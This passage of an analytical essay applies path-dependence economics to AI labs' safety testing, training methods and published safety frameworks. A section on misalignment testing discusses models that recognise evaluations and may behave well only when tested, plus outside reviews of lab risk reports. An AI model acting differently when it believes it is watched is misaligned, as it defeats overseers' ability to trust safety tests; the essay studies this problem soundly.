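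So partly shared learning can turn a near-consensus into a complete one, but it cannot create a consensus among labs that start out evenly divided. Bassanini and Dosi (1998) reached a similar conclusion about countries in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*. Whether countries converge on one standard, as they did for video recorders, or keep different ones, as with French and English keyboards, depends on how strong spillovers are between countries relative to within them. In a later extension, *Heterogeneous agents, complementarities, and diffusion*, Bassanini and Dosi (2000) derived the conditions under which each country has its own monopoly while the world market stays divided. This corresponds to the case of private learning, with labs in place of countries.

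Published methods and shared evaluators therefore do more than save money. An evaluator that works for several labs carries lessons from one to another, which raises the shared part of *r*. The effect on lock-in is mixed, because a lab that can easily learn a rival's method can also leave its own more easily.

### When gains depend on market share

In Arthur's model, the hundredth adoption adds as much to the payoff as the first. Auriol and Benaim (2000), in *Standardization in Decentralized Economies*, asked what happens when the gain from others' adoption grows faster or slower as a standard spreads. As in Arthur's model, adopters arrive in random order and do not look ahead. But the payoff depends on a standard's share of all adoptions so far, multiplied by a number that reflects how well the standard suits the adopter.

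If the gains from A and B at their current shares are *u* and *v*, and tastes are spread evenly, the chance that the next adopter picks A is *u* / (*u* + *v*). A's share tends to rise when this chance is higher than its current share and fall when it is lower. The long-run result therefore depends on how the gains change with share. The table shows what happens when A and B are equally good and A has 60 percent of adoptions.

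| Gains from others' adoption | Example, for a share *x* | Chance that the next adopter picks A | General result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (each extra point of share adds more than the last) | *x*² | 69% | One standard, possibly the worse one, with lock-in |
| Linear (each point adds the same) | *x* | 60% | The better standard wins, without lock-in |
| Concave (each point adds less than the last) | √*x* | 55% | Standards coexist unless one is much better, without lock-in |

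In the convex case, A's lead keeps growing, and an early accident can decide which standard wins. In the concave case, the lead shrinks until the two standards have equal shares. In the linear case, A's share has no tendency to rise or fall if the standards are equally good, but even a small difference in quality decides which one wins. If A is 20 percent better, the next adopter has a 64 percent chance of picking it when its share is 60 percent and a 34 percent chance when its share is 30 percent, so A tends to gain share from any starting point.

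Auriol and Benaim explain the shapes with a choice between two cities. Someone who has already bought a car with the steering wheel on one side can move to a city where, with even odds, everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, or to a city where half the drivers do each. Anyone would choose the first, so the gains are convex. Their examples of linear gains are telephones and fax machines, where each additional subscriber is one more person to call. The gains from personal computers are concave, because once there is plenty of software for a machine, its owner gains little from further sales.

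Linear gains produce lock-in in Arthur's model but not in Auriol and Benaim's, because Arthur counts adoptions while Auriol and Benaim use shares. A lead of five adoptions always means five extra lessons in Arthur's model, but in a market of 1,000 it is only half a percentage point of share. Counting seems right for learning, since what labs know from 50 uses of one test does not shrink when they run another test 500 times. Shares are more suitable for gains such as comparability, where a lab or its customers care about what fraction of the industry's results they can compare.

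Auriol and Benaim associate safety with the convex case and conclude that it calls for regulation or mandatory standards. In one of their examples, a fire in Baltimore, the danger came from incompatibility itself, because fire crews from the surrounding area could not connect their hoses to the local couplings. When two labs use different biology tests, the difference does not endanger anyone, provided both tests are good. A practice therefore does not belong in the convex case merely because it concerns safety.

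Most of the technical gains look linear or concave in the number of participating labs. If labs share reports of attacks on their models, the first few labs will probably reveal the most common attacks and the tenth will add less. Each additional lab with comparable results gives customers one more lab to compare. If these were the only gains, several tests would coexist or the best one would win, and none would be locked in. Labs have different thresholds for biological risk, which is consistent with coexistence, but it may be too early for them to have converged.

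Public expectations are the most likely source of convex gains. A lab that doesn't publish system cards faces little pressure to explain itself when only two labs in ten publish them, but much more when the other nine do. The pressure to conform would then rise fastest as the last labs adopt the practice, and the practice might become hard to abandon. But this depends on people noticing and caring, which is hard to assume for the more technical tests.

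Auriol and Benaim also assume that gains rise with adoption, but for some safety practices they may fall. Arthur's example of falling returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Few people can design a serious test for biological weapons, and if every lab wanted the same specialists, their fees would rise. A lab might also learn less from a test that others have already run on similar models than from a new one. The first lab to publish a safety framework stands out more than the twelfth.

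In Arthur's model, falling returns prevent lock-in. If each use of a method lowered its payoff by 0.5 instead of raising it, even labs that prefer A would choose B once A led by five. A's lead could therefore never exceed five, and both methods would stay in use.

The assumption that a safety practice is worth more to a company when others adopt it looks safer for costly restraint, such as pauses. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge to pause implies that the pledge would have been worth more to the company if others had kept one too. Because wider adoption may raise the gains from pauses but lower the gains from certain tests, a single model is unlikely to cover both.

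### History can matter without increasing returns

Page (2005) argues in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to determine a long-run outcome.

Increasing returns are not sufficient for early choices to decide which option wins, because one option's returns may rise so much faster that it wins almost regardless of those choices. In the example of the two testing methods, suppose each use of A adds 0.1 to its payoff and each use of B adds 3, so both have increasing returns. A lab that prefers B will abandon it only if the first 21 labs all choose A, which has a probability of about one in two million, and otherwise B soon takes over.

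Page's historical example is the petrol car, which competed with steam and electric cars around 1900. All three technologies got cheaper and better with use, but Page thinks petrol would have won even if history had been rerun a million times. Arthur uses the same case to argue the opposite. He suggests that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead, and that steam might have proved better with equal development. They disagree about how fast steam would have improved, which nobody can observe. Anyone who claims that labs are locked into an inferior evaluation will face the same problem, because the alternative will have had much less use.

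Page uses an urn containing one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball to show that increasing returns are not necessary. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was red, they add a maroon ball, and if maroon, a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing red lowers the chance of red on the next draw from one in four to one in five, so no colour has increasing returns. But it raises the chance of drawing red or maroon from one half to three fifths. Early draws therefore have a lasting influence on which pair dominates.

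Safety practices could reinforce each other. For example, a lab that has just finished a biology evaluation may have no immediate use for another one, but it now has biologists on staff and results that show a need for safeguards. Those safeguards then need testing, which gives the biologists more work. A lab that began with cybersecurity would develop different practices.

Page mainly argues that constraints cause path dependence. In the familiar story, each new QWERTY typist makes the layout more valuable to others. Page points out that this alone would not keep a rival layout off the market, because people could buy both keyboards. History matters because someone who has one typewriter gets little from a second, and because the spread of QWERTY reduces the value of learning anything else. Arthur's model has the same constraint, since each adopter picks only one technology.

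This matters for labs because they can run several tests on the same model. If they could easily run both methods, experience with A would not lead them to drop B, however large *r* was. They have to choose between tests only when something is scarce, such as money, specialists or time before a launch.

A hypothetical safety team has a fixed budget of $10 million a year. A biology programme would cost $6 million and be worth 8 to the lab, in arbitrary units. A cybersecurity programme would also cost $6 million but be worth 12. The team can't afford both, and each would require long contracts with specialists. If someone proposes the biology programme first, the team approves it and has too little money left for the better programme when it is proposed a year later. If the proposals arrive in the opposite order, the team ends up with the cybersecurity programme. The order determines the outcome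 even though neither programme gains value with use and no other lab is involved.

The result depends on two further conditions. First, the decision-maker in Page's model cannot reverse an approval. The long contracts are therefore essential, because a team that could move its money freely every year would switch. Second, the team must fail to foresee the second proposal, or it would have waited. A larger budget would remove the problem, since with $12 million the team could fund both proposals.

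A budget constraint locks in each lab separately, so labs with different histories would end up with different practices. Labs with the same history could still end up with an industry-wide practice. If a frightening biology result led ten labs to commit their budgets in the same year, they might all run biology programmes for as long as the contracts lasted. A lab whose contracts had ended could then drop its programme without losing any benefit that depended on the other labs, even though the shared practice would look like a standard from the outside.

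## Practices kept because of experience and past investment

Arthur's model shows how accumulated experience could lock in a practice, but not that this has ever happened. Nuclear power is one of the best-known possible examples. An electricity company gains little from owning the same kind of reactor as its neighbours, since every kind can supply the same grid. So if one design came to dominate for reasons other than merit, compatibility probably isn't the explanation.

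### How light water won

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Other designs use heavy water, gas or liquid metal. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water dominated largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and paid for much of its development. Light water was entrenched by the time rival designs were ready for the market, although Cowan considered it inferior for generating electricity.

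*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, gives a more favourable picture of light water. The naval prototype started up in 1953. Over the next decade and a half the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for experimental reactors of many types and subsidised demonstration plants run with electricity companies. Companies completed thirteen plants that had begun in the demonstration programme, eight of which used light water. The other five each had a different design. They were a heavy-water reactor, a fast breeder, a gas-cooled reactor, a sodium-graphite reactor and one that used an organic liquid.

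Light water did best in these trials, and the Commission then focused on improving it. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete light-water plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon followed. Both companies lost a lot of money on the fourteen plants they sold this way, but the low prices reassured other buyers, who ordered 44 more in the next year and a half without a price guarantee. By the time the first full-scale plants opened in the late 1960s, electricity companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts (roughly seventy large reactors), committing themselves to light water for a generation with almost no evidence of what full-size plants cost to build or run.

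Plants completed after 1975 took more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those completed after 1985 cost more than three times as much as those completed before then, even though the industry had gained experience. Gillespie and colleagues call this a "reverse learning curve". They point to larger and more complex designs, stricter safety rules, and the fact that about half of the companies that bought reactors bought only one, which left them little chance to apply what they had learned. Costs might have risen even further without experience, but it is hard to argue that light water won because it became cheaper with use. Its early lead seems to have helped mainly by giving buyers confidence.

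### Why an untried option stays untried

Cowan built a general model of this kind of competition in 1991. Liebowitz and Margolis describe its two mechanisms in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Each trial of a technology improves it, as in Arthur's model, and also reduces uncertainty about how good it is. The second mechanism can favour an established technology even if use does not improve it, because users know what they are getting.

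Suppose a lab has a familiar test that is worth 6 to it at each release, in arbitrary units. A new test is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and the lab can learn which only by trying it. The new test is worth 5 on average, so a lab that thinks only about its next release will keep the familiar one. If the lab tries the new test, it loses 1 on average at that release but has an even chance of gaining 3 at every later one. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the lab expects at least one more release after the trial.

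The incentive is weaker when the benefits go to others. If ten labs each planned a single release and could see one another's results, the first to try the new test would on average lose 1, while the other nine would together gain 13.5. Each would therefore prefer another lab to go first. The same problem arises in farming. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (Wolff and Recke, 2000) concludes that markets supply too little experimentation with new methods, and recommends public trials on working farms.

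A single trial may also be misleading. Suppose a good reactor design has a 30 percent chance of failing at its first plant and a poor one has a 90 percent chance. If the design was equally likely to be good or poor beforehand, one failure lowers the probability that it is good to 25 percent. Few companies would then pay for a second plant, even though 30 percent of good designs would fail at their first.

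This may have happened to some of light water's rivals. The Fermi fast breeder never entered commercial operation, and the American programme had no second breeder to compare it with. Pathfinder, a light-water plant, also never entered commercial operation, because of problems with the equipment that further heated its steam. But people could judge light water by seven other plants, so they didn't have to blame light water itself for Pathfinder's failure.

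Experience abroad suggests that at least one rival deserved a longer trial. Canada built a fleet of heavy-water reactors, and in the 1980s these regularly ranked near the top of world tables for load factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant delivers. Their record shows that heavy water could work reliably on a commercial scale, which a single American demonstration plant could not establish. A high load factor doesn't make a reactor cheap, however, because construction accounts for much of the cost of nuclear power.

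### Pest control and the neighbours

Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, used the same theory to explain why farmers still rely mainly on chemicals to control pests, despite many claims that integrated pest management is better. The integrated approach combines crop rotation, natural predators and close monitoring, and tolerates some crop damage where preventing it would cost more than the damage. Wolff and Recke applied Cowan and Gunby's analysis to tomato growing in Ghana.

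Both of Cowan's mechanisms seem to operate there. Farmers learned which chemicals to use and how to apply them, while knowledge of the older methods faded. They could also see insects dying in a sprayed field, but the benefits of crop rotation are harder to see. Chemical control had also received about five times as much research funding as biological control, and farmers who used integrated methods reported trouble persuading lenders to finance anything other than pesticides.

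However, pest control is an imperfect example of lock-in through experience because it also has a network effect. Farmers who use integrated methods get better results when their neighbours use them too. If the neighbours spray chemicals, the spray drifts across field boundaries and kills the predators that integrated farmers depend on, and predators that wander into a sprayed field die there. A biology test, by contrast, works as well as before when a rival lab stops testing, even if the rival can now launch sooner.

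The case is also weaker evidence than it looks that an inferior method prevailed, because Wolff and Recke explicitly assume that chemical control is inferior for farmers and for society, and refer readers to other studies for the comparison. Pesticide subsidies further complicate the case, because they would have encouraged heavy use even if experience had made no difference.

Their account includes a case where lock-in ended after a bush fire destroyed cocoa plantations in Ghana in 1983. The existing trees had been a reason to keep growing cocoa. Once they were gone, replanting would have required a large investment, so farmers turned to vegetables, which needed little money at the start and brought in income quickly.

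### When is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory might choose a power system that shapes its operations for decades, having correctly foreseen the consequences. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third degree, a better option was available and someone knew it, but people ended up with the worse one. The third degree also covers mistakes that persist even though correcting them now would be worth the cost of switching.

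Only the third degree is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists have rarely, if ever, documented a case. They think people often establish the first or second degree, which is easy, and then write as if they had established the third. They expect avoidable errors to be rare mainly because anyone who knows of a large improvement can usually profit from it. For instance, the owner of a better technology can subsidise early users and recover the money later.

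Their best example is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax machines in 1975, two years before the rival VHS format reached American shops. VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax had only 12 percent of the world market. Owners of the same format could swap tapes and rent the same films, so Betamax should have had a network effect as well as a head start. It lost both advantages because buyers wanted the longer recording time and Sony's rivals had good reason to promote VHS.

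The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged case of the third degree. Paul David claimed that typists were stuck with an inferior layout, drawing on 1944 US Navy experiments which suggested that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout would pay for itself within ten days. If that were true, an employer with its own typing pool could have profited from retraining them without waiting for anyone else to switch. Something other than coordination would then have to explain why employers didn't.

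In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a sympathetic review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work, Lewin (2001) says the experiments were not very reliable. August Dvorak owned the patent on the rival layout and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Liebowitz and Margolis strongly suspected that he had helped run the tests. In 1956 a more carefully controlled study for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak rather than on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis claimed only that there was no scientifically acceptable evidence of a real advantage for Dvorak, not that QWERTY was the best possible keyboard. David promised a reply on the historical facts, but Lewin knew of none a little over nine years after their original criticism.

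If light-water reactors were as good as their rivals, as the American trials suggest, their dominance is first-degree path dependence. If heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors would have proved better with equal development, it is probably second-degree, because buyers in the 1960s had no full-scale operating results for any of the designs. Liebowitz and Margolis distrust claims about what would have happened with more research, which they call "hypothetical path dependence", because nobody can prove or disprove them. Cowan's second mechanism has this problem, as did the dispute over steam cars.

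They do accept that Cowan's model describes the third degree in principle, because a central planner could prevent the error by paying for the trials that private buyers avoid. But America's Atomic Energy Commission was close to being such a planner, and it did pay for trials of rival reactors. It is unclear whether one plant of each type was enough.

Cowan made a good case that light-water reactors took the lead because of an accident of naval history, but didn't show that a better reactor lost out. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the famous examples don't establish avoidable error. But their argument that such errors will be rare depends on someone being able to profit from correcting them, which is often not possible with safety practices. If a better biology test would mainly protect the public, the lab that pays for it can't collect from the people it protects. Avoidable errors could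 therefore be more common in safety testing than in keyboards or video recorders.

### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback has been used long enough to gain both of Cowan's advantages. Labs have years of ratings, instructions for the people who produce them, and engineers who know how to keep the training stable. Labs also know many of the method's faults, such as a tendency to produce models that flatter users. A completely new method might have fewer faults, but labs wouldn't yet know what they were.

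The general approach has persisted, but labs have changed its parts quickly. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model guided by written principles replaces people in judging which answers are less harmful. A year later, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the main model directly, without a separate model to predict ratings. By 2025 leading labs were also training their models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. Earlier investment in human ratings did not prevent any of these changes. A lab could make them without waiting for its rivals, and could often keep using the ratings it already had.

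Rapid turnover of models makes such changes easier. Some American reactors may run for sixty years, so a mistake in choosing one lasts a long time. A lab trains new models every few months and can change its method each time, as the Ghanaian farmers could after the fire, although its staff and software carry over from one model to the next.

How much this matters depends on how much experience carries over from one release to the next. If half of what a lab learns about a method at one release still applies at the next, its useful experience can never exceed two releases' worth (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). A lab that switches to a new method will have 1.75 releases' worth after three releases, almost 90 percent of the maximum. If 90 percent carries over instead, the maximum is ten releases' worth, and the lab will have only 27 percent of it after three releases. Nobody seems to have measured the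 real rate, but labs have changed their methods quickly, which suggests that either the rate is not very high or the new methods were good enough to make up for the lost experience.

The second mechanism may become stronger as labs have to justify their safety claims in more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a structured argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. It argues in part that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) unlikely in the current ones. A lab that adopted an entirely different training method would weaken this argument, even if the method were safer, because it would have to replace its track record with direct evidence about the new model, which is harder to get.

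This gives labs a reason to be conservative, but perhaps not a large one. Anthropic also says that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which it lists as one limitation of its argument. The more likely such changes are, the less useful a track record with smaller models is.

Research may narrow in a similar way to practice. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, cite Cowan's reactors as a warning and find that the diversity of topics in AI research has stagnated. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic research, and more influential. They did not measure the diversity of alignment methods, so their findings provide little evidence about whether training on human feedback has crowded out alternatives. Their history of deep learning is more encouraging, because it shows that a neglected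 method can come back after decades if circumstances change enough. Researchers had worked out many of deep learning's central ideas by the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the hardware and data became available in the 2010s.

Training on human feedback looks like first-degree path dependence, or second-degree if a better approach turns up later. To show third-degree path dependence, someone would have to identify a better method that labs could already use and explain why they don't. Critics have found many faults in current methods, but those faults don't show that a better method is available.

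### Evaluation software and long-running tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models, in 2024. As people use it, they find errors and add ready-made tests, and more engineers learn how it works. These are the benefits of experience that Arthur and Cowan described, and they are separate from the convenience of sharing software with others.

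Inspect has also displaced other tools. METR, the evaluation group, had built its own platform, Vivaria, and run many of its best-known measurements on it, but still moved to Inspect. Its investment in Vivaria evidently did not keep it there, and users' investment in Inspect might not keep them if something clearly better appeared. Test writers would have to translate their tests, but coding agents can do much of that work. If Inspect becomes the usual choice, this would be first-degree path dependence unless someone finds a serious defect in it.

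A long-running series of tests is harder to replace because its value depends on using the same test each time. If a lab has given every model the same set of tasks for three years, it can see how fast the models are improving. Results from a new set of tasks would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

METR faced this problem with its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in early 2026, it retested a number of earlier models to connect the old series to the new one. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. If testing one model costs $100,000, as in the earlier illustration, retesting five would cost $500,000. That would discourage frequent changes but wouldn't prevent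 an important one. The bigger obstacle may be that outsiders can't retest old models once labs retire them.

Past investment can also discourage a lab from giving up testing altogether. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running its replacement. Suppose again that a test costs $1 million to design and $100,000 to run. Skipping the test at the next release saves $1.1 million for a lab that has not yet designed it, but only $100,000 for a lab that has. By the same logic, a better test with the same costs would have to be worth at least $1 million more over its lifetime to justify replacing the old one.

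This is a modest form of lock-in that doesn't need other labs to take part, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't reduce the cost of delaying a launch, which could easily be larger than the cost of the test. It also lasts only as long as the test is useful. Once models get nearly every question right, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and the lab has to decide whether to spend another million dollars on a new one. A lab that wanted to cut back on testing could do so most easily then, by not replacing a test that everyone agreed was obsolete.

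### Could a weak test become entrenched?

As models improve, their scores on ability tests approach 100 percent, so it is easy to see when those tests become obsolete. It is harder to tell when a misalignment test is too weak. A lab might place a model in a situation where it could deceive its user or disable a safeguard, and check whether it does. The lab hopes it does neither. A good test of a safe model will give that result for years, but so will a test too weak to reveal misbehavior. A weak misalignment test could therefore survive much longer than a weak ability test, while building up a record that looks reassuring.

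A model that recognises tests makes this more likely, because it may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably higher now. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

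Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its August report, listing as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

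This matters for entrenchment because the tests and the models' limited abilities both supported the conclusion that risk was low. As long as models are not capable of causing a catastrophe, a lab with weak tests and a lab with strong ones can both correctly report low risk, so experience will seem to support the weak tests. If abilities grow and the tests stay the same, the long record of correct conclusions will be little evidence that the next one is correct.

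The evidence supports at most second-degree path dependence for the tests that Anthropic used. When researchers designed the first misalignment tests, they had little reason to expect that models would become good at recognising them. Labs now know that models can do this, so continuing to rely on those tests would be third-degree path dependence if a better, affordable option were available. Partial remedies include making tests more realistic and examining a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, but it is still unclear whether any of these is good enough to replace current tests. Adding them to the existing tests would be easier, and the main obstacle to doing so is cost.

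Anthropic's recent record suggests that weak practices can change fairly quickly when outsiders examine them. In October 2025, the company published a trial assessment of misalignment risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an independent review by METR. The stated purpose was to practise for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. Anthropic then produced further reports covering more kinds of risk, and METR continued to review them.

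The reviews have often been critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for the automation of AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The criticism may have had nothing to do with the change of threshold, and the new threshold is not necessarily better. Still, neither the threshold nor the argument behind it was too entrenched for Anthropic to revise within six months.

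The terms of the reviews changed even faster. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not use the veto or remove anything. For the November review of another part of the same report, METR received extensive additional non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether the missing material was important to the findings. A year of experience with the more restrictive arrangement did not lock it in. However, Anthropic and METR could change it without asking any other lab to do the same.

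## Practices that spread by imitation

Experience and past investment can keep a practice going inside one lab, but they don't explain very well why twelve companies published similar safety frameworks in little more than two years. Most of the twelve had no earlier framework to learn from or protect. An obvious alternative is that the companies copied one another. Some reasons for copying would hold a practice in place much more firmly than others.

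### Copying as a way of learning

In an informational cascade, people sensibly follow earlier choices and disregard their own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose ten labs decide in turn whether to adopt a new biology test, which is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each lab runs a private trial that correctly shows whether the test is useful 70 percent of the time. It can see which earlier labs adopted the test but not what their trials found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it trusts its own trial.

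The first lab follows its own trial. The second does too, because the first lab's choice is no stronger evidence than the second lab's own result. If both adopt the test, the third lab can infer that two trials went well. Even if its own trial went badly, the test is still 70 percent likely to be useful, so it adopts too. The fourth lab knows that the third would have adopted the test whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from that choice. The fourth lab and every lab after it are therefore in the same position as the third, and all ten adopt the test based on two trials.

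An outsider who mistook the ten adoptions for ten independent good results would put the odds that the test is useful at almost 5,000 to 1, when the correct odds are about 5.4 to 1. A useless test has a 9 percent chance of passing the first two trials. If the first two labs disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next two, which raises the overall chance that the labs adopt a useless test to about 15 percent. They are equally likely to reject a useful one.

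A cascade can make a practice universal, but very little evidence can end it. Suppose an outside group publishes one failed trial, no more reliable than the labs' own. This cancels one of the two good results, so the next lab whose own trial goes badly has evenly balanced evidence and turns the test down. The same would happen after a hundred adoptions, because those after the second added no information. In Arthur's model, by contrast, every adoption makes the leading method harder to replace.

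Cascades are also less likely when labs publish their results as well as their choices. The model also assumes that each lab wants to know whether the test is useful to the lab itself. If a test mainly protects the public, a lab that sees others adopt it may become convinced that it works but still have no reason to pay for it.

### Copying to fit in or avoid blame

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike under three kinds of pressure. These pressures can spread a practice whether or not it works well. When organisations are unsure what to do, they copy peers they consider successful or respectable. Professionals with similar training carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. And organisations often answer to the same authorities, such as a government or a major funder.

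In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, Kahan and Klausner (1996) looked for similar pressures behind the standard wording in company charters and bonds. Part of their explanation is learning, since a familiar clause is quick to draft and lawyers know how courts have interpreted it. Firms also benefit if others keep using the clause, because courts will continue to clarify it and investors will still understand it. Kahan and Klausner call this a network benefit, so contracts are not a pure case of standardisation without network effects. But they think some standard clauses are poor, and suggest two further reasons why lawyers keep using them.

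One way practices spread by imitation is herding. A lawyer may look incompetent if their own clause fails, but only unlucky if everyone else used the same clause. The same could apply to the head of safety at a lab. Suppose the standard biology test misses a dangerous ability 5 percent of the time, and the lab could design one that misses it only 4 percent of the time. If the head of safety loses 10 units of reputation for a miss with the standard test and 20 for a miss with an unusual one, the expected loss is 0.5 units with the standard test and 0.8 with the better test.

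Herding of this kind probably locks in a practice more strongly than a cascade does, because a lab is protected from blame only while other labs use the same test. Strictly speaking, this is a network effect, though it doesn't involve compatibility. Herding can keep a weak test in place as well as a good one. It also depends on outsiders noticing failures and blaming someone for them, and if most labs stopped testing, they could spread the blame among themselves in the same way.

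The other reason is status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. In an experiment that Kahan and Klausner describe, researchers gave some people a lottery ticket and others three dollars, then offered to swap one for the other. Of those who started with a ticket, 82 percent kept it, but only 38 percent of those who started with cash traded it for a ticket. A survey of electricity customers in California found a similar pattern. About 60 percent of those with reliable, expensive service preferred to keep what they had, as did about 60 percent of those with cheaper, less reliable service. Only about 6 percent of each group preferred the other group's service.

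Kahan and Klausner made no claim about how much any of this matters for contracts, but later research suggests that old wording persists. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2019) found that most of half a million commercial agreements did not specify which court would hear a dispute, and attributed the omission to this kind of persistence. Buccola and Hoffman argue in *Precedent Terms* that even sophisticated parties start from the terms of recent deals and negotiate over departures from them. A lab's lawyers and safety staff may well treat last year's framework the same way. Still, a bias observed with a three-dollar ticket might have little effect when a test is holding up a major launch.

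### Why organisations keep old routines

Paul David, the economist who made QWERTY famous, offered a different explanation for persistence in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), which asks why organisations keep arrangements long after the original reasons for them have gone. The American central bank, for example, still has twelve regional banks, which reflects the influence of big-city banks on the 1913 law that created it.

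David gives three reasons. People often coordinate by repeating what they did last time, because each expects the others to do so. Organisations also develop their own codes and channels for passing on information, which take effort to learn and would lose their value if the organisation changed them. Finally, rules have to fit together, so replacing one can disturb several others.

Anthropic's framework is a small test of this account. When the company rewrote it in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause and stopped specifying safeguards for more distant levels of capability. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it kept the officer who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for reporting violations and the yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. David's account would predict this, since staff used the procedures regularly and other routines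 depended on them, while nobody had yet carried out a pause. But a reporting channel also costs far less than a pause, which may fully explain the difference.

These are reasons for one organisation to keep its own routines. They would apply even if no other lab had a framework, and they don't explain how the routines reached other labs.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the start-up Magic in July. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only these four frameworks by September 2024.

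The next group came after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, signatories without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft.

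Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve of them had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two others with partial documents. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none either.

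*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that all twelve published frameworks describe some form of oversight and a way to update the policy, and that eleven include measures to prevent theft of the model. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, but the other risks vary by company. Six frameworks cover the automation of AI research, which Meta's leaves out. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation. Cohere's concentrates on more familiar harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

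### Imitation or a common cause?

Similar frameworks don't prove that companies copied one another. Any company worried about catastrophic misuse of its models would probably think of biological weapons and cyberattacks without reading a rival's policy.

Shared details that the problem does not dictate are better evidence of imitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that OpenAI and Meta give similar criteria for deciding which risks to cover, including that the harm be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose those same phrases. Meta's framework came out two months before the version of OpenAI's that contains them, so OpenAI may have borrowed from Meta, even though OpenAI adopted a framework first. Other resemblances are weaker evidence. Microsoft grades risks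 as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first framework did, but computer security specialists had long used the same four labels for software flaws.

Companies could also have got the same ideas from the same people. METR offers example frameworks in *Published company policies* and invites labs to ask for help with their own. It has also tested models from several labs. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped to write the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Staff who change jobs probably spread ideas too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who led early work on human feedback at OpenAI, later founded the research centre from which METR grew. But nobody seems to have traced a particular clause to a particular person's move.

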